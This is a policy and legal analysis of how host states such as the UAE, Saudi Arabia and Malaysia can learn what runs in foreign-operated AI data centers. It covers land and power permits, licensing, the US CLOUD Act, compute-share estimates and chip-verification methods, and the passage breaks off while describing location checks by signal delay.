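# Host-state jurisdiction over foreign-operated AI data centers

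## Who owns, runs and uses a foreign-operated data center

A foreign-operated data center is located in one country (the host state) and run by a company headquartered in another (the home state). For large AI facilities, the home state is often the United States. Both states have overlapping legal claims over what goes on inside. The arrangement is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those made up 48% of the total investment value, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the US share of investment value was 56%.

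An official in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who wants to know what is running in a Microsoft data center in the city may not know whom to ask. The company that put up the building may own little more than the walls and the cooling. Microsoft runs the machines but rents them out to others, and it is subject to US as well as UAE jurisdiction. Elsewhere, an official might not even be able to find out who the operator is. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator from public sources for 53% of the projects on their list.

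### The parties at the Microsoft sites

The United Arab Emirates is a federation, so the host-state official may work for a federal ministry or for the government of one emirate. The state is also much closer to the industry than a regulator normally is. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the country's biggest project, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 2026 Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times.

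The home state is the United States, which has controlled these sites most directly through export licences for advanced chips. In November 2025, Microsoft had its licences while G42 was still waiting for its own, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

A data center and the land under it can have different owners. Khazna Data Centers, the Emirati developer behind most of Microsoft's AI sites in the United Arab Emirates, began in 2012 with money from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investor. According to S&P Global (2025), Mubadala held a majority of the company and the land on which Khazna had built. This does not establish who holds the land under the newer sites, so the official would do well to check the land registry first.

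Khazna designs and builds data centers and leases the space to hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that run cloud data centers at very large scale, according to Semafor's *UAE’s biggest data center firm eyes US expansion* (2025). In late 2024, Microsoft and G42 executives told US researchers visiting the UAE that Khazna and G42 were building three data centers for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts (MW) and one of 100 MW. The researchers' report, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives estimates for each site that total 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

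The 100 MW site is in Ajman, a different emirate from Abu Dhabi, which would matter to an Abu Dhabi official planning an inspection. Blackridge Research's commercial profile, *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, lists 20 data halls of 5 MW each and calls Microsoft the "anchor tenant", but this doesn't establish whether anyone else rents a hall there. In a statement carried by Zawya in November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW through Khazna, due to start coming online before the end of 2026. The telecom company du is also developing a site worth around 2 billion dirhams with Microsoft as main tenant, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026).

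The figures CSIS used for Khazna's ownership date from 2021 and show G42 with 60% and the telecom company e& with 40%. According to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*, e& has since agreed to sell its whole stake for $2.2 billion. On 26 March 2025 Khazna (2025) announced two new minority shareholders, MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI fund, and Silver Lake, a US private equity firm. G42 remained the majority owner, and Microsoft and G42 still called Khazna a G42 subsidiary that November. Microsoft, a tenant of Khazna, owns part of G42 through a $1.5 billion equity investment, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board.

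Microsoft, the operator, runs the servers and sells access to them as Azure, its cloud service. Nvidia supplies the chips. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that its earlier licences had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that licences approved in September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It also reported more than $4.6 billion of capital spending on its data centers in the country. This suggests that Microsoft owns the chips, but it did not say outright that it holds legal title. Title would matter if the host state wanted to freeze or seize the equipment.

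The figure of 60,400 chips for the newer shipment is in A100 equivalents. The shipment consists of GB300 chips, each far more powerful than an A100, so an inspector would count many fewer than 60,400 and might wrongly conclude that some were missing. The host government's publicity gives much the same total. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans to invest $15 billion* gives a figure of over 80,000 A100-class chips, but it reports what Microsoft presented to the crown prince, so it is weak evidence that anyone in the government had counted them.

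The software has several owners. Microsoft owns Azure. Core42, the G42 group's cloud company, has built a layer on top of Azure that encrypts data for government and regulated customers. The AI models that run on the chips come from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers.

The customer is whoever rents the computing. G42 executives told CSIS, for example, that they expected M42, the group's healthcare company, to become a strong customer of Microsoft's new facilities. M42 had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a government genome project. M42 has its own users, such as doctors who look up results in its software. These doctors have no contract with Microsoft, which may see them only as traffic from M42's account.

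G42 is the landlord's parent company, a software partner and a customer. An Emirati official with a good contact there could probably learn a great deal informally, whether or not she has a right to the information. An official in a country without a company like G42 would have to rely on such a right.

### Facility, customer and workload monitoring

"What is being run there" can mean at least three things, and different parties hold the answers.

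Facility monitoring covers the equipment on site and how the building is working. Under a contract announced in February 2026, Presight, which is also majority-owned by G42, is to give Khazna a central command centre to monitor assets, capacity, incidents and energy across its sites in real time, according to Zawya's *Khazna and Presight sign commercially significant contract*. The platform draws on building systems, so it should show when a hall is drawing more power or a cooling unit is failing, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it shows who has rented the servers.

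Customer monitoring covers who rents the computing and who owns or controls those customers. The operator usually runs a know-your-customer check, verifying a client's identity and ownership before opening an account, much as a bank does. If a newly formed trading company in Dubai asks for two thousand chips and its real owner is a firm in a third country, the check should reveal that. G42 showed the CSIS researchers documents describing such checks, with particular attention to customers who train frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

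Workload monitoring covers the jobs a data center runs. Microsoft and G42 executives told CSIS that the new sites were for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests, rather than training new ones. An official who wants to check that this is still true a year later needs evidence about the jobs themselves. Power readings may provide a hint, but a customer list is not enough, because the same customer can do both kinds of work in the same week. Only the operator and the customer can see the jobs directly, and even the operator's view can be partial when the customer encrypts its work.

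Standard security controls at these sites cover where the chips are and who can enter. CSIS researchers thought that remote access and patterns of compute use also needed monitoring, and that existing frameworks might not do this adequately. They toured one 21 MW site and said they could not fully verify G42's claims about its controls, which suggests that officials can't rely on a guided tour to verify them either.

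### Who may make the rules, and who can enforce them

Two principles of international law give the two states their claims. The territorial principle allows a state to govern conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows a state to govern its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues take both from the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard American legal reference. The UAE has a territorial claim because the data center is on its soil, in Ajman, and the United States has a nationality claim because Microsoft is a US company. Neither claim cancels the other, and the country whose citizens' data is on the servers may bring a third.

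A state can often make rules that cover conduct abroad, but it normally cannot send officers into another country to enforce them without that country's consent. The UAE can send an inspector to Ajman and question people in the country, where Microsoft reports having almost 1,000 employees and related staff. It would need US consent to send her to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, to inspect records kept there. The United States can order the headquarters to hand over records, but its officials need Emirati consent to walk through a data hall in the UAE and read serial numbers.

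Richardson and colleagues argue that claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give a government control, which depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Their 48% therefore measures how much foreign capacity the United States could try to reach through US operators, not how often an attempt would work. They also argue that building at home does not guarantee a host state sovereignty over a facility that a foreign company runs. That seems right, though the point can be overstated. A host that controls the grid connection and entry visas has many ways to make a company respond, but it may have no way to get a specific fact about a particular computing job.

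The practical way for both governments to exercise jurisdiction is through the operator. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and others, suggest that operators could keep records of compute use, check that AI companies are doing what they promised, and enforce regulations. The operator would then be working for two governments that may want different things.

### Why a government would want to look

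The reason given most often is diversion, meaning that chips, or the use of them, end up with someone who should not have them. The simple case is theft. CSIS stressed a harder case: customers can use chips remotely, so computing power can reach the wrong people while the chips stay in the data center. The US government worries mainly about diversion to China. The UAE also has an interest in preventing diversion, because its future supply of chips depends on American confidence.

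Governments also worry about dangerous uses, such as a customer renting chips to prepare cyberattacks. The host has an obvious interest when the targets are its own banks or ministries. But letting a government see what customers are doing can also be dangerous. CSIS cites *Wired*'s reporting that the Emirati government and the firm DarkMatter spent years covertly hacking and surveilling journalists, activists and opponents, and says that G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter. A customer aware of such a history would want limits on what the host can read. Customers outside the United States similarly worry about American demands for their data, which is part of the appeal of Core42's encryption.

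Large training runs are a separate concern, because a government may want to know that someone is building a very capable model before the model exists. Training runs are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. An H100 can do about 10^15 of them a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, 50,000 H100s, CSIS's lower figure for Ajman, would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. In two months they would reach 10^26, the threshold that California uses to define a frontier model. One building in a small emirate could therefore host a run that a regulator on the other side of the world would want to know about. Microsoft says it uses its chips there for something else, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

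A government may also owe reports or assurances to other governments. The UAE has committed to preventing diversion and to working with the United States on customer checks. A future treaty on large training runs could require more of the UAE and every other host state. A state that has no way to check a data center itself would have to meet such a duty by forwarding whatever the operator told it.

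### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

In the UAE, Khazna controls about 71% of existing data center capacity and runs about 30 live sites, according to EnterpriseAM. The planned UAE–US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on 26 square kilometres, about thirty times the combined size of the three Microsoft sites that CSIS described. G42 is to build the campus and run it with US companies, to provide computing for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

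Much less than that exists. The first 200 MW are due in 2026, and accounts of progress differ. *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an article in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, described them as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company who said that work had never stopped. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion article in The National, said in late October that it was unclear how far the work had got and that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in September Reuters's sources said that the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, a host state that expected to monitor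 one site will have to monitor many.

Saudi Arabia has a more mixed set of builders. It was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both US and Chinese operators. Humain, the national AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced a plan with Nvidia in May 2025 for up to 500 MW over five years. Khazna has also picked two areas of the kingdom where it hopes to build for US hyperscalers. These plans do not show how much capacity was running in 2026.

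Malaysia's data center building boom is centered in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. In 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion in the country over four years, and Amazon has promised about $6.2 billion by 2038. These multi-year totals are a poor guide to the megawatts in service in 2026. Malaysia has no counterpart to G42 behind most of its data centers, so an official in Kuala Lumpur with the same question would first have to work out which of several landlords to contact.

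## Finding the host state's legal powers and their limits

No single statute in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia entitles an official to know what a foreign operator's chips are doing. She has to rely on several laws written for other purposes, such as regulating landlords and telephone companies or investigating burglaries. Most of these laws give her information about the facility, and a few give her information about customers. Information about workloads comes mainly through criminal investigations. She should check whom each law binds, because a landlord, for example, can disclose only what it knows.

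### Land, power and building permits

A host state has the most legal leverage before a data center is built. According to *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025), most data center projects in the Gulf don't own their land outright. They typically hold a long-term *musataha*, which is a right to build on someone else's land, or a usufruct, which is a right to use it. Whoever grants such a right can attach conditions, such as a yearly count of the equipment on site. Where the landowner is a state investor, the government could require this count through the lease without passing a law. Adding the condition later would need the tenant's agreement.

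In the UAE, much of this power belongs to the individual emirates. Abu Dhabi regulates its own electricity sector under its Law No. 2 of 1998, while Ajman gets its electricity from Etihad Water and Electricity, a federal company. Abu Dhabi officials therefore don't control the land registry or the electricity metering for Microsoft's 100 MW site in Ajman.

Saudi Arabia introduced new building rules in September 2026. According to Ajel News' *Saudi ministry sets unified regulations for commercial data centers* (2026), a commercial data center needs Civil Defense approval, a valid commercial registration and the consent of its supervising authority before it gets a municipal licence. It must also have security monitoring systems and engineers' certificates for the design. An inspector could use these requirements to learn about the facility, such as how a hall is cooled, but not who is paying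 for the servers in it.

In Malaysia, the states control land, so a federal official in Kuala Lumpur has to work with the Johor government on a data center there. Under the National Land Code, a foreign company needs the state authority's approval to acquire land, and under the Town and Country Planning Act 1976, the developer needs planning permission from the local authority. Electricity is a federal matter. The Energy Efficiency and Conservation Act 2024 requires consumers that use more than 21,600 gigajoules a year to appoint an energy manager and report their energy use. That is a constant load of about 0.7 MW, which any sizable AI data center far exceeds.

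Permits can hold up a project. Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks at 30% of the Malaysian projects in their data, compared with 12% across all countries. The most common causes overall were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. They don't break down the causes for Malaysia, so we can't tell how many of the projects there were held up by permits.

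Cutting off electricity is an indiscriminate way to get information, though. If a government did this because an operator refused to name one customer, all the other customers would lose service too, and some of them may be the government's own ministries.

### Company and cloud-service licences

Company law can reveal who owns a customer without the operator's help. The UAE's Cabinet Resolution No. 109 of 2023 requires companies to disclose their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and Malaysia added a similar duty to its Companies Act in 2024. If a newly formed Dubai trading company is renting two thousand chips, the registrar may already have its owner's name on file. But the official must first know that the company is a customer, and the register won't help identify the owners of a customer incorporated in Singapore or Delaware.

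Saudi Arabia has the most developed licensing system of the three. Its regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), adopted the *Provision of Data Centers Services Regulation* in August 2023. The regulation applies to companies that control a data center and sell space, power and cooling in it to others, according to *Dawn of the Data Centres* by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company. These companies must register each site separately and renew every three years. They must also update CST on power capacity, connectivity and certifications, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A summary of the rules in the trade publication Edge Middle East also lists a right of inspection.

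The first draft was blunter. *Data Centers Regulation*, from CITC (now CST), would have required companies to provide "any reports or information requested" and to admit an independent auditor whom the regulator chose. An official should check the final Arabic text before relying on that wording. Even if it survived, it would give the regulator less than it seems to, because the "customer" in these rules is whoever rents space for servers, which will usually be the cloud provider. A data center operator that complied fully could provide only the cloud provider's name, such as Google or Microsoft.

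The operator comes under a second set of rules, CST's *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations* (2023). A provider that doesn't yet qualify for full registration can register provisionally for a year. To do so, it must state what type of cloud service it offers, which data center it uses and whether it is the owner or a tenant there, according to CST's *Registration Guide in the Qualifying Category for Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2023). CST can exempt anyone from these requirements at its discretion, and the guide gives "mega infrastructure projects" as an example, so operators of the largest AI sites could end up disclosing the least to the regulator.

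Many renters of AI chips will be abroad, and an earlier version of these rules, reproduced in CYRILLA's *Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework*, applied in full only to customers with a residence or address in the kingdom. For other customers' data in Saudi data centers, it imposed only a few duties: reporting major security breaches, taking down unlawful content, and notifying the authorities of violations of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these duties bound any provider that owned, operated or offered access to the data center.

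The current version still covers cloud data centers in the kingdom as well as customers there, according to Meenagh, Koroleva and colleagues (2025) in *Technology, Media and Telecommunications*. Nick O'Connell, a partner at Al Tamimi, found that it had dropped the duty to report major cybersecurity incidents. A provider must still tell CST and its customers about breaches of user information once it learns of them. None of these accounts describes a duty to hand over a list of foreign customers or to report a large training run.

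The UAE has nothing so systematic at the federal level. Dubai's Electronic Security Center certifies cloud providers that want to serve the emirate's government, which gives Dubai some control over those services but not over an operator whose customers are all private or foreign.

Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 is less specific than the Saudi rules and may reach further. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission has required cloud providers to hold a class licence since January 2022. Section 73 of the Act lets the commission order any person to produce information or documents relevant to its functions. On its face, this power could cover customer records and even usage logs. An operator could object that supervising AI training is not one of the commission's functions, and it isn't clear who would win.

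### Telecoms, cybersecurity and data-protection law

General telecoms law adds little about data center tenants. The UAE's Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2003, for example, gives the telecoms regulator authority over licensed companies such as du, which is building a data center with Microsoft as its main tenant. The regulator can question du, but du is only the landlord of that site.

Telecoms law can also limit what the official can obtain. The Saudi rules are based on the *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2022), available in an official translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers. CST's *Implementing Regulations of the Telecommunications and Information Technology Law* (2022) include a chapter on protecting user information and confidential communications. An operator that doesn't want to answer a broad request would probably cite that chapter first.

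Cybersecurity law gives the host more direct oversight of the computer systems. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority carries out technical assessments of sensitive systems and checks compliance with its controls, as Meenagh and colleagues describe. Its draft cloud controls of 2020 would have required providers to report every year on their ability to access or decrypt customers' data, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia’s Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*. A host with such a report would know in advance which questions the operator could answer. Whether providers actually have this duty depends on the final controls that the authority adopted.

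Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires operators of critical information infrastructure to assess their risks every year, undergo an audit at least every two years and report incidents within hours. It also lets the national cybersecurity agency demand information from them. The UAE's Information Assurance Regulation of 2020 similarly imposes security controls on critical entities. Both apply only to infrastructure or entities that count as critical. A cluster that trains models for a company in California may serve nobody in Malaysia, and an outage there would barely affect the country, so the government could have trouble arguing that the site is critical.

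Data-protection law covers personal data, so it applies to some AI work more than others. The UAE's Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 requires companies to keep a record of how they process personal data and show it to the UAE Data Office on request. The Data Office could learn a lot about M42's genetic work from that record, but it might learn almost nothing about the workload of a customer training a model on computer code.

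Some of these laws also control where data may go. The Saudi cloud regulations bar registered providers from moving government agencies' data out of the kingdom unless another law allows it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations including data localisation requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) describes strict localisation duties for personal data too. Such rules keep the disks within reach of a Saudi court but don't help the court read them if they are encrypted.

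These data protection laws are unlikely to protect customers much against the host state. The UAE's law does not cover government bodies, and Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 does not apply to the federal or state governments. A customer worried about government surveillance has to rely on its contract, its encryption and the courts.

### Criminal search and seizure

A criminal investigation is the host state's most direct route to workload information. In the UAE, prosecutors can order searches and seize evidence under the Criminal Procedure Law, Federal Decree-Law No. 38 of 2022. Saudi Arabia has a Law of Criminal Procedure, and its Anti-Cyber Crime Law defines many of the likely offences. Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code is the most explicit of the three, because section 116B entitles police conducting a search to access computerised data and to obtain the passwords and decryption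 codes needed to read it.

All of these powers depend on a suspected offence. Training a very large model is not a crime in any of the three countries, so a prosecutor would need grounds to suspect something else, such as a customer using the chips to hack into a bank's systems. The powers can therefore help after something has gone wrong, but they are nearly useless for routine monitoring.

A search may also recover little useful evidence. One job can be spread over thousands of chips, and much of the evidence is in working memory, which is lost when the police cut the power. The technicians in the building may not have the passwords. Section 116B gives a Malaysian officer a right to them, but if the only person who knows them is an engineer in Seattle, the officer again depends on the company's voluntary cooperation.

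### AI-specific duties

New AI laws fill few of these gaps so far. Saudi Arabia has no AI statute, and its AI guidelines are non-binding unless another law gives them force, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The draft Global AI Hub Law would reduce the host's powers by letting foreign law govern some data centers. The UAE has also relied mostly on principles and charters, according to Crowell & Moring. Malaysia's government was preparing an AI governance bill in 2025. The country's main binding rule aimed at AI hardware requires a permit to move certain American chips out of the country.

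A host that wanted to hear about training runs above 10^26 FLOP would therefore need to legislate, but it could probably do so without asking operators to read anyone's code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. It concludes that this information is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to count the compute used. Confirming what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require direct access to the customer's code and data. A statute that asked only for billing records and basic technical data would be easier for operators to accept.

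### Which laws apply in a free zone

Gulf states have set up many free zones, where foreign companies get special rules, and the phrase covers two quite different things.

The Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) are financial free zones, which Federal Law No. 8 of 2004 exempts from federal civil and commercial laws. They have their own courts, company registers and data-protection rules, and their legal systems follow English common law. Federal criminal and anti-money-laundering laws still apply. A federal prosecutor can therefore investigate a hack inside ADGM, but an official who wants an ADGM company's ownership records has to request them from ADGM's registrar. Telecoms and cybersecurity rules are not clearly civil or commercial, so officials should take legal advice before assuming that these rules do not apply inside the zones.

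DIFC also has one of the region's few binding rules on AI. Its Regulation 10, adopted in 2023, covers autonomous systems that process personal data, so a company that trained a large model without personal data could fall outside it.

Ordinary free zones, such as those for logistics or technology, remain under most federal law. Their exemptions usually cover foreign ownership, customs and business licensing. The zone authority is often both landlord and licensor, so an official could sensibly contact it first. Malaysia's zones under the Free Zones Act 1990 are mainly customs areas and have no separate courts or privacy laws. Saudi Arabia's NEOM development, however, has its own regulatory framework.

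A company's registered address can differ from the location of its servers. Hajjaji notes that ADGM and DIFC are popular places to register the holding companies that own data centers. The data center itself may be 100 kilometres away, where the emirate's building code and federal law apply in the usual way. Registering the owner in ADGM changes which court hears disputes between shareholders, but it doesn't bring the data center under ADGM's jurisdiction.

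### The home state's claim and the CLOUD Act

The United States can demand data from the operator's headquarters instead of from the data center. The best-known law for doing so is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over a Microsoft customer's emails in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft refused to comply because they were stored abroad, and a federal appeals court agreed with the company in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

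The Act did not create a new kind of order. Investigators still have to use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets different standards for different information:

- For the contents of a customer's files or messages, they normally need a warrant, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.
- For other records, such as logs of when a customer used the service, they need a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to an investigation.
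- For basic subscriber details, such as a name, address and means of payment, a subpoena is enough.

The order goes to a company that offers the public either electronic communications or computer storage and processing. Microsoft qualifies because of Azure, but a landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling probably doesn't. The company must also be within the jurisdiction of American courts. A company headquartered in the United States is, and a foreign cloud company can be if it does enough business there.

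The company then has to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world the data is stored. The Act does not define the phrase. American courts already apply it in civil lawsuits, where some judges ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents and others ask whether it could get them in practice. If Microsoft's billing system in Redmond holds the records of a customer in Ajman, Microsoft clearly possesses them. Control is less clear if a separate Emirati company holds the data, employs the staff and keeps the encryption keys, because Microsoft might then have neither the right nor the ability to get the data. If Microsoft has only an encrypted copy, the Act doesn't oblige it to decrypt it.

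The CLOUD Act created a narrow right for providers to object. Within 14 days of an order for contents, a provider can ask the court to cancel or change it if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs both countries' interests. To qualify, a government must have an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and must give providers a similar right to object in its own system.

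The CLOUD Act agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia came into force in 2022 and 2024. As of mid-2025, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia had no such agreement. If obeying an American order would break Emirati law, a provider would have to rely on comity, which allows a court to decline to enforce the order out of respect for another country's laws. The CLOUD Act leaves this older doctrine in place, but judges have wide discretion in applying it.

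An agreement would matter even more for requests in the other direction. US law generally bars American providers from giving the contents of communications directly to a foreign government. A Malaysian prosecutor who wants them from Microsoft may have to ask the US Justice Department for help and wait, often for months. Under an executive agreement, she could send her order straight to the company. The order would have to concern a serious crime, identify a specific account or person, and be open to review by a court or another independent authority. It could not target Americans or people in the United States.

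To get such an agreement, a country has to satisfy the US attorney general that its law offers robust protection for privacy and civil liberties, and Congress then has 180 days to object. The reporting on DarkMatter would make that hard for the UAE to show. A host might fairly argue that the arrangement is lopsided, since American investigators can use the Act to demand data stored in Ajman without any agreement.

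The CLOUD Act covers data that already exists, usually sought for a particular criminal investigation. It does not require an operator such as Microsoft to start counting chip-hours or classifying its customers' jobs, or to tell anyone about a large training run.

A duty of that kind would need another legal basis. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, was a step towards one. Heim and colleagues describe its plan for cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The remaining US rules come mostly from export controls.

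### How much computing the American claim could cover

The best public estimate of how far this operator-based claim reaches comes from the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues found in 123 countries, after searching 193. The full breakdown by operator follows, with value again meaning investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
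|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company, neither US nor Chinese | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The US share of value is uncertain because of the unidentified operators in the last row. It would stay at 48% if none of them were American and rise to 84% if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, US firms have about 75% of the value.

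The paper also makes a global estimate of 76%. It takes 54% as the share of the world's computing capacity inside the United States and adds 48% of the remaining 46%. This estimate may be unreliable because the 54% comes from a Synergy Research Group count of hyperscale data centers, while the 48% comes from a mixture of data centers, supercomputers and cloud projects, some of which have not been built yet.

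Investment is also an imperfect measure of compute. A billion dollars buys more chips where land and labour are cheap, and bulk buyers pay less per chip. The data come from public announcements, which are scarce for sensitive projects and for China. They also predate the largest Gulf deals, including Stargate UAE and Humain's plans with Nvidia, both from May 2025. Those deals could raise or lower the American share, because US companies are involved but state-backed Gulf companies have leading roles.

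The definition of an operator matters particularly for the CLOUD Act. The researchers counted a company if it ran the data center or provided cloud services in it. Their starting list of operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space for other companies' servers. US authorities can turn to an American landlord, but it may hold none of the data that investigators want.

### Jurisdiction and control in Saudi Arabia

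Saudi Arabia is a good test of how much control a government gains in practice by claiming jurisdiction. Google Cloud and the kingdom's Public Investment Fund have announced a $10 billion partnership to build and run an AI hub with Humain, according to Crowell & Moring. Suppose a foreign company rents several thousand chips there, and a CST official wants to know whether the company is training a frontier model.

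She clearly has jurisdiction, since the chips are on Saudi soil. She should be able to learn from the registration records who runs the site and how much power it can draw, but she has to ask Google for the customer's name and the nature of the job. If Google refuses and she can show that this breaks the rules, the maximum fine under the telecoms law is 25 million riyals (about $6.6 million), according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*. That is less than 0.1% of the announced investment.

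She could threaten to suspend Google's registration. Suspension would hurt Google far more, but it would also hurt the Public Investment Fund, which has money in the project, and every Saudi customer of the service. A private request from the fund might work better, with the kingdom using its position as an investor to get the information it failed to get as a regulator. Hajjaji notes that sovereign investors in the region may have consent rights over key operational decisions, and a partner with such rights can withhold consent until it receives the information.

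The American claim looks stronger on paper than it would be in practice. A US prosecutor who suspected a crime could get a court order for Google's records on the customer, and Google, which is based in the US, would find it hard to refuse. Without a suspected crime, she could not use the CLOUD Act to demand the records. And if they showed only that an account had used a lot of chips for six weeks, she would know little more than her Saudi counterpart.

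Of the three, only Google could look up the account and cut it off the same afternoon. Each government's control depends on how much pressure it can put on Google. Saudi Arabia has leverage that most hosts lack, because Chinese companies also operate data centers there and could in principle take over some of the business. But in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the chip type, the design was American, so if Saudi Arabia replaced Google with a Chinese operator, it might still have to wait for a chip licence from Washington.

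## Working out what the host can observe

A legal right to information is of little use until the host's officials know who holds the information and how it could mislead them. The host can itself measure much of what happens at the facility level. For information about customers, it depends on the operator's records. For information about workloads, it must either trust the operator's readings or install its own instruments.

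### Deliveries, electricity and satellite images

Customs records are an easy place to start, because the host already has them. An import declaration lists a quantity, a value and a recipient, and the accompanying air waybill or bill of lading describes the contents. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate shipping papers as weak evidence on their own, because sellers can forge them or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They are writing about American enforcement, but a host has the same problem. Import records also show only what arrived, not what has since broken, moved to another site or left the country, and a declaration for "servers" may not show whether they contain AI chips.

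Electricity use is harder to fake. The utility knows how much power it has agreed to supply and how much the site draws. If a site with a 100 MW connection draws only 20 MW, its halls are mostly empty or its machines are mostly idle. The official should ask what a published figure covers, because some include only the computing equipment and others also include the cooling. The announcement of Microsoft's 200 MW expansion, carried by Zawya, didn't specify which. A power reading doesn't identify the equipment either, since ordinary cloud servers and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of electricity.

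Satellite images show construction work, substations, backup generators and rooftop cooling units. They are most useful to foreign governments and researchers, who can't visit the sites. A host might still use them to look for undeclared sites or to follow progress at many sites at once. They will show less of the UAE's planned campus if parts of it are built underground.

### Inspections and serial numbers

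An inspector in the data hall can compare the operator's inventory with the chips in the racks without checking every chip. Suppose the inventory for Ajman lists 50,000 chips and 500 of them (1%) are missing. If she looks for 300 chips picked at random from the inventory, the chance that she finds all 300 is about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At three minutes a chip, the check would take two people a day. The same sample would probably miss the theft of ten chips.

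Serial numbers can mislead an inspector. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection.

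A better test is attestation, which verifies the identity of a sample of the chips. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed answer that only the holder of that key could produce, so a replica with a sticker on it would fail.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the United States ask operators to send in chips, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. They suggest American embassies as the collection points, but a host could use its own laboratory. Operators already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year needed replacing in one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s), so removing a few more shouldn't cause much disruption.

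Live video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing tour of a data hall. The inspector can make faking it harder by choosing the route as she goes and asking staff to hold up a code she has just given them.

### Location checks by signal delay

An inspection shows where the chips were on one day. Location verification is meant to cover the days between inspections. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends a challenge to a chip, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay.

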